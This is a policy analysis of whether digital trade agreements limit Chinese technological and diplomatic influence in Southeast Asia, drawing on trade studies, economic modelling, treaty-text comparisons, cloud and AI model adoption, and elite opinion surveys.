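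An American critic could object that Singapore gives Chinese companies a respectable base from which to use rules Washington helped write. Singapore could reply that those companies must obey its laws while they are there, and that excluding them would send them to places with weaker regulators. Neither argument shows how well Singapore can tell a genuine regional business from a company set up to evade foreign restrictions.

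### Malaysia and Vietnam compared

Malaysia and Vietnam both belong to ASEAN, the CPTPP and RCEP, but they have dealt differently with the two powers.

| | Malaysia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| With the United States | Reciprocal trade agreement signed in October 2025, not in force | Joint statement in October 2025, with an agreement still under negotiation |
| With China | RCEP and the upgraded China–ASEAN agreement | The same, with the data articles delayed until January 2027 |
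| WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce | Among the 40 participants of March 2026 | Not among them |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding member | Not listed as a founder |

Malaysia has promised more to both the United States and China, and its promises could conflict over where data may go. If its American agreement took effect, Malaysia would have to let businesses send data "across trusted borders", and Washington might urge it to treat China's border as untrusted. Blocking transfers to China would ordinarily breach Malaysia's commitments to Beijing. But Malaysia could call the restriction a security measure, and China has agreed not to dispute those. The exceptions that let China keep its own data laws would also let Malaysia do what Washington asked, although Beijing could still retaliate outside the treaty.

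A second conflict could come from the talks on source code that China and ASEAN are supposed to start by December 2028. If the talks produced a new digital agreement, Malaysia might have to consult the United States before signing it. A simple ban on forced disclosure of source code would probably cause little trouble, because Malaysia would be offering Chinese companies roughly what it has already offered American ones.

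Vietnam's promises conflict more with its own laws than with one another. The CPTPP commits it to a strict ban on local server requirements in its dealings with Japan and Australia, and its 2022 localisation decree still causes friction. From January 2027, a looser version of the ban will also apply between Vietnam and China. If Vietnamese officials ordered a Chinese cloud company to store records in Vietnam, Beijing could ask for consultations, but Vietnam would decide whether the order was necessary.

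An agreement with the United States could make this harder. Washington might ask Vietnam to exempt American companies from the decree in return for a lower tariff ceiling. If Vietnam exempted only American companies, China could complain of discrimination, which is the only complaint about a data restriction that a China–ASEAN tribunal could easily hear after 2031. Vietnam could avoid the complaint by exempting all foreign companies, but then American pressure would also have opened the market to Chinese cloud providers.

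### Indonesia's network equipment

The two sets of promises conflict most directly over network suppliers. Indonesia has promised the United States that it will use only suppliers that do not compromise its networks, though this commitment is not yet in force. Article 9.16 of the China–ASEAN chapter says a government may not stop telecoms companies from having "the flexibility to choose the technologies that they use". If Indonesia barred private operators from buying Huawei equipment, China could argue that the ban took away this flexibility.

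Indonesia could answer that "technologies" means kinds of network, such as fibre or satellite, not brands. That is the more usual reading of such clauses, and the original TPP had a similar clause. Indonesia could also rely on an exception for legitimate aims such as network security, but, unlike under the data articles, it would have to show that the restriction did not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The five-year delay on litigation does not cover this article. Indonesia's safest course would be to test every supplier's equipment against the same published standard, which Huawei's equipment might meet.

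## Do the rules limit Chinese influence? The argument tested premise by premise

Indonesia could keep its promise to Washington about network suppliers and still buy from Huawei, so persuading a government to sign a rule is different from reducing China's influence over it. To get from one to the other, advocates of the strategy need four premises:

1. Digital trade rules change what governments and companies do.
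2. When one group of countries writes rules, others adopt them.
3. A country bound by the rules relies less on Chinese technology.
4. Keeping China out achieves more than binding it from within.

The case for using digital trade rules against China depends on nearly all of the listed premises, whereas an exporter who only wants open markets needs only the premise that the rules change behaviour.

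### What to count as influence

Market share, which seems the easiest measure of Chinese influence, depends on which companies count as Chinese. Momentum Works, a Singapore consultancy, estimated that in 2023 Shopee handled 48% of Southeast Asia's platform e-commerce by value, Lazada 16.4%, and TikTok Shop and Tokopedia 14.2% each. Alibaba controls Lazada and ByteDance owns TikTok, so the Chinese share was about 31%. TikTok bought control of Tokopedia in January 2024, and counting Tokopedia as Chinese would raise the share of the same 2023 sales to about 45%. Shopee belongs to Sea, a Singapore company in which China's Tencent has a large stake, and counting it as Chinese too would raise the share above 90%.

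Influence could also mean that other countries adopt Chinese-style law. Data localisation alone is a poor sign of this, because Indonesia introduced a requirement in 2012 for some companies to keep data centres in the country, five years before China's Cybersecurity Law took effect. A better sign is a more distinctive rule, such as one creating an official category of "important data" that companies need approval to send abroad.

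Diplomatic alignment, or which side a government takes when the United States and China disagree, is the hardest to measure. The evidence includes votes, memberships and officials' opinions.

A country can be wary of China and still adopt similar data rules. Vietnam disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, and for years its telecoms operators avoided Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. Yet in November 2024 it passed a law that lets officials classify data as "important" or "core" and restrict its export, much as China's Data Security Law does.

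### Small and uncertain effects on trade

Economists usually test the effects of trade agreements with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. They then check whether countries with an agreement trade more than predicted.

Guimbard and Umana-Dajud (2026), in *E-Commerce Provisions and Free Trade Agreements*, applied a model to 76 agreements with e-commerce provisions. From 1998 to 2015, countries linked by these agreements traded about 22% less in goods than countries linked by agreements without such provisions, other things being equal. The provisions probably didn't cause this gap. The countries that signed them were, on average, nearly twice as far apart as the comparison countries and traded only about a quarter as much with each other, and the model may not fully adjust for such differences.

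Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time removes the lasting differences between pairs. The gap then disappears, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 7% less trade to 15% more. Guimbard and Umana-Dajud put less weight on this version because few pairs gained e-commerce provisions during the period. They also found no significant effect on services trade, and no sign that adding more provisions or making them enforceable helped. The provisions were, however, associated with more trade between richer countries.

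*The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (Sisto and van der Marel, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It covers industries where relatively many companies use AI, and 137 agreements with provisions that matter to AI, most of which do not mention it. Agreements with the fullest set of binding provisions were associated with about 13% more trade in these industries between 2000 and 2020, and those with the fullest set of non-binding provisions with about 12% more. If the provisions had no effect, chance alone would produce results this strong 5% to 8% of the time.

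The results by subject are less encouraging for the strategy.

| Subject of the provisions | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duties on digital goods | More trade | None in the sample |
| Data protection | More trade | No clear effect |
| Data flows and localisation | No clear effect | More trade, on weak evidence |
| Newer data and AI subjects | No clear effect | More trade |
| Intellectual property, including source code | No clear effect | No clear effect |

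American negotiators worked hardest for binding rules on data flows, localisation and source code, and none of these shows a clear benefit. However, the table reports nine tests, and none of the positive results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. The differences between rows could be due to chance.

Physical infrastructure seems to matter much more than digital trade rules. *The Impact of Digital Technology on Digital Trade and Welfare* (2026) covers exports of digital services from 2005 to 2021, with a focus on Central Asia. A one-standard-deviation improvement in digital infrastructure was associated with 43% more of these exports, while digital provisions in trade agreements had a negligible effect. The 43% is a correlation, and countries with good networks probably have other advantages too. Still, the finding should worry anyone who hopes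 to compete with China mainly through treaties, because Chinese companies build a lot of infrastructure.

None of these studies provides much evidence about the strictest rules in Asia, because their data end in 2015, 2020 and 2021. The CPTPP took effect at the end of 2018, and DEPA's data articles became enforceable only in 2024.

Vietnam shows more directly how a government behaves under the CPTPP. Its 2018 Cybersecurity Law appeared to require foreign online companies to store Vietnamese users' data in the country. The 2022 implementing decree imposed this duty on domestic companies, but it applies to foreign companies only in ten sectors, and only if someone has used their service to break the law and they have failed to cooperate with the authorities. The CPTPP mainly protects foreign companies, so this is roughly what one would expect from a government that took the treaty seriously.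 But foreign companies had also lobbied against the law, and Vietnam wanted their investment, so the treaty may not have been decisive.

### What a split between blocs would cost

Trade statistics show the effects of past agreements. The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) uses a model of the world economy to estimate the effects of larger changes. It models national data laws, not treaties, so its results are best read as a guide to the effects a treaty could have if it succeeded in changing those laws.

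Abolishing every existing localisation law would raise world output by only 0.18%, because storing data locally adds little to most companies' total costs. Bans on sending data abroad are far more damaging. If every country restricted transfers to every other, world output would fall by 4.5%, and Southeast Asia's by about 11%.

The model also includes a scenario in which the world is split into geopolitical blocs and each side requires case-by-case approval before data can go to the other. In this scenario, world output falls by 0.94% and exports by 1.76%. The regions containing most of the eastern bloc, including East Asia, lose most, while Europe and North America lose less because they trade more within their own bloc. This outcome might appeal to someone willing to accept some economic losses in the West in order to hurt China.

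In the model, lower-middle-income countries gain 0.2% of output from the split, because many of them belong to neither bloc and can keep trading data with both. This assumes that Washington and Beijing would allow it, which they might not. If they do, a country like Indonesia has an economic reason to stay out of an exclusive bloc.

All these figures depend partly on an online questionnaire that 85 businesses completed in 2022, and about a third of them said they did not know what the regulations would cost them. The OECD and WTO describe the scenarios as hypothetical, and the scenarios' ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

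### American wording has spread further than American limits

The evidence that rules spread is much better. Researchers can use software similar to plagiarism checkers to measure how much treaty text negotiators copy. IELP Blog's *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016) quotes a study by the political scientists Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg, who compared the TPP with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. The United States had signed all ten of the agreements most similar to the TPP.

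Obama's claim that the United States was writing the rules was therefore accurate about the TPP. Frank (2023), in *Power by Proxy*, compared RCEP with 110 other agreements, counting a match wherever at least six words in a row were the same. A disproportionate share of RCEP's text also came from American wording, even though the United States took no part in the talks. Most of that wording came through governments that had negotiated the TPP. Wording specific to China's earlier agreements was largely absent, although China was the largest economy in the talks.

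This is evidence against the common description of RCEP as a Chinese rulebook, but it doesn't show that American policy won, because a few new words can reverse the effect of a copied clause. For example, RCEP's data articles share much of the CPTPP's wording but let each government judge its own restrictions. Frank acknowledges that the method is better at finding what negotiators copied than what they deliberately left out.

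*Data Regulation through Trade Agreements* (Lee, 2023) traces where each type of data provision first appeared. Of 379 trade agreements signed since 2000, 134 had provisions on data. Agreements signed by the United States introduced seven new types, those signed by the EU two and those signed by China one. Agreements signed by Singapore also introduced seven, which fits its habit of drafting rules before others do.

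These counts should be read with some care. Five of the American firsts come from a single agreement with Jordan in 2000, and four of those concern data protection. The first ban on localisation appears in a 2014 agreement between Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, although American negotiators were already seeking one in the TPP. China's only first is the promise in RCEP to discuss data flows in future, but the EU and Japan had made each other a similar promise in 2018.

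Lee also looked for groups of countries that share one power's data provisions and found none. Governments seem to choose provisions agreement by agreement. This should ease fears that Asia will divide into separate legal zones, but it is also a problem for anyone who hopes to build one.

National laws have spread along different paths from treaty clauses. Thailand's 2019 privacy law and Indonesia's 2022 one both borrow heavily from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, although neither country had a trade agreement with the EU that required it. Vietnam adopted its Chinese-style data categories while it was bound by the CPTPP. Indonesia, which has never belonged to the CPTPP, relaxed its 2012 localisation rule for most private companies in 2019. Two countries are limited evidence, and both have added other restrictions since, but they show that joining a strict agreement does not reliably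 keep Chinese-style law out and that a government may loosen its rules without one.

### Chinese technology in countries with strict rules

The rules would reduce reliance on Chinese technology only if they made Chinese products less attractive than others. A free-flow clause does not obviously do this, because it helps Alibaba's cloud business as well as Amazon's.

Alibaba Cloud opened its first data centre in Malaysia in 2017 and its third in July 2025, more than two years after the CPTPP took effect there. It also expanded in 2025 in Thailand, which is outside the pact. In June 2024 a Malaysian minister said that ByteDance would spend about $2.1 billion on an AI centre in Malaysia. Alibaba's cloud business is still much smaller than that of Amazon, its main American rival. Gartner, a research firm, gave Alibaba 7.9% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2023, compared with 39%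 for Amazon, and most of Alibaba's cloud revenue came from China.

Purchases of network equipment show no connection with trade rules either. Malaysia's first 5G network used equipment from Ericsson, a Swedish company. The operator of the second chose two Chinese suppliers, Huawei and ZTE, when Malaysia was already a CPTPP member. Vietnam's operators began to accept Chinese 5G equipment in 2025, six years after the country joined the pact. According to Reuters, a group that included Huawei won a $23 million contract, and ZTE won others worth more than $20 million. Vietnam's CPTPP commitments had not changed, but the United States had announced steep tariffs on Vietnamese goods.

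AI models that anyone can download are an even harder case for the strategy. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds a model called Sea-Lion for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions were built on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore has signed nearly every strict digital agreement in the region, and none of them discouraged the choice. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of worldwide downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models did.

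American companies also choose Chinese AI models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and many smaller firms were using them, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The firms chose the models because they cost little, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairs wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to support American alternatives, but they did not propose a trade agreement to do so.

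Relying on a downloaded model also differs from relying on a cloud service. If the Jakarta shop rents computing from Alibaba, its customers' records sit on Alibaba's machines, and Alibaba can end the service. If the shop downloads Qwen and runs it on its own computer, no records need to go to China and Alibaba cannot take the file back. The shop still faces the risk of hidden flaws or political bias in the model, and the cost of switching later. Counting downloads and cloud services alike as "Chinese market share" would overstate how much control Beijing gains from the downloads.

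One episode suggests that Washington can change what its partners buy. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, and her office withdrew the statement about a day later. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach American export controls. The CPTPP would not have stopped the project, and Malaysia had not yet signed its agreement with the United States.

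These cases cannot show that strict rules have no effect on Chinese market share. Countries that accept such rules tend to have open economies, good networks and many foreign investors, which also attract Chinese companies. Singapore would probably host a lot of Chinese technology whatever treaties it signed. A fairer test would compare Malaysia with Thailand before and after November 2022, when the CPTPP took effect for Malaysia. However, Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, and much of the demand moved to Malaysia, so a change in Chinese market share there might not measure the effect of the CPTPP.

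### Opinion among Southeast Asian elites

The best-known evidence on alignment is an annual survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research body in Singapore. For the 2026 edition, the institute surveyed 2,008 people in all 11 ASEAN countries between 5 January and 20 February, according to Thairath's *Survey Shows ASEAN Slightly Leans Toward China Over the US* (2026). It asked them whether ASEAN should align with China or the United States if it had to choose one.

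| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2025 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 2026 | 52% | 48% |

The respondents are opinion leaders, as Asian Pacific Post's *Southeast Asia Tilts Toward China* notes, so the survey does not measure public opinion. If samples of this size were random, a four-point swing in a year would probably be more than chance. Because they are not random, part of the swing could come from differences in who answered each year.

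The question also forces a choice that most respondents would rather avoid: 55.2% preferred an approach centred on the region's own autonomy (Malay Mail, 2026). Respondents may choose China without trusting it. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, a commentary from the institute itself, reports that more respondents worry about China's growing economic and political influence than welcome it. Asked what could worsen their view of China, 30.3% named interference in ASEAN countries' domestic affairs.

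Digital trade rules probably did not cause these swings. Malaysia and Cambodia signed American agreements with digital clauses between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, and regional opinion then moved towards China. Tariffs and wider American foreign policy are more plausible explanations. More than half of the respondents in 2026 called US global leadership their biggest geopolitical concern, according to CFR's *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026). Most also saw China as the region's most influential economic power, while about 15% named the United States. If officials resent Washington for making them sign under threat of tariffs, their countries could become less aligned with it after accepting the rules. The survey cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the tariff threats.

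Governments may not follow elite opinion. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, uses South Korea, Singapore and India to argue that capable middle-sized powers gain from uncertainty about AI by delaying commitments, aligning on some subjects but not others, and offering themselves as go-betweens. The argument is theoretical, and Tran does not measure how much influence these tactics bring. But it fits Singapore's behaviour well, and it implies that signing an American text is weak evidence that a government has taken America's side.

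### Exclusion and engagement judged by their results

The CPTPP did not admit China in 2021, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had. The only available test, a weaker one, is to compare what people predicted with what then happened.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Obama, 2015: China will write the rules if the United States does not | The United States left, the other members kept its data rules, and RCEP borrowed American wording with much looser exceptions |
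| Brookings, 2021: standards could fall without American leadership | DEPA's data rules became enforceable in 2024, but the WTO text lost its data rules after the United States withdrew its proposals |
| Zhou Nianli: Washington will dominate the region's digital rules and shut China out | Washington suspended its own digital talks in 2023 |
| Feith, 2022: China would join the CPTPP, break its rules and weaken them | Untested, because members have not opened talks with China |

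American and Chinese commentators both overestimated how steadily the United States would pursue its own strategy and underestimated Japan and Singapore, which kept strict rules in place without the United States. The rules' survival therefore seems to have depended less on American participation than Obama suggested, though that participation may have had more effect on how many countries accepted them.

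Feith's prediction matters most for choosing between exclusion and engagement, and the closest evidence on it is China's record at the WTO. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled that China had discriminated against foreign payment card companies in favour of its own network, UnionPay. China did not reject the ruling, and it later changed its rules to let foreign companies apply for licences. American Express got permission to process domestic payments in 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture got it in November 2023. By then most people in Chinese cities were paying by phone with Alipay or WeChat Pay. A supporter of engagement can say that China eventually complied. Feith could answer that compliance is worth very little if it comes after rivals have taken the market, which would be a good point about a business that changes as fast as AI.

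Vietnam, a one-party state with ideas about controlling data similar to China's, is the closest test case within the CPTPP. Its more lenient treatment of foreign companies than domestic ones supports the case for engagement, but its adoption of Chinese-style data categories does not. China is much larger and harder to pressure, so other members might be even slower to challenge it than they have been to challenge Vietnam.

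Groups that exclude China can make their data rules stricter without a Chinese veto, as DEPA's members did in 2024. This protects the text of the agreements, but Chinese companies have kept growing in the countries that signed them, as the Malaysian and Singaporean cases show.

The economic modelling favours engagement only if restrictive governments change their laws, which Feith doubts China would do. The OECD and WTO estimated that world output would rise by 1.77% if the most restrictive countries loosened their data laws and countries with no rules adopted safeguards, and fall by 0.94% if the world split into blocs.

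China loosened its data export rules in March 2024, while it was waiting to join both the CPTPP and DEPA. Supporters of a hard line can attribute this to the wait, and supporters of engagement can attribute it to the prospect of membership. Foreign investment in China had also fallen sharply in 2023, which would have been reason enough. Chinese officials had all these motives, so the timing does not show which one led to the change.
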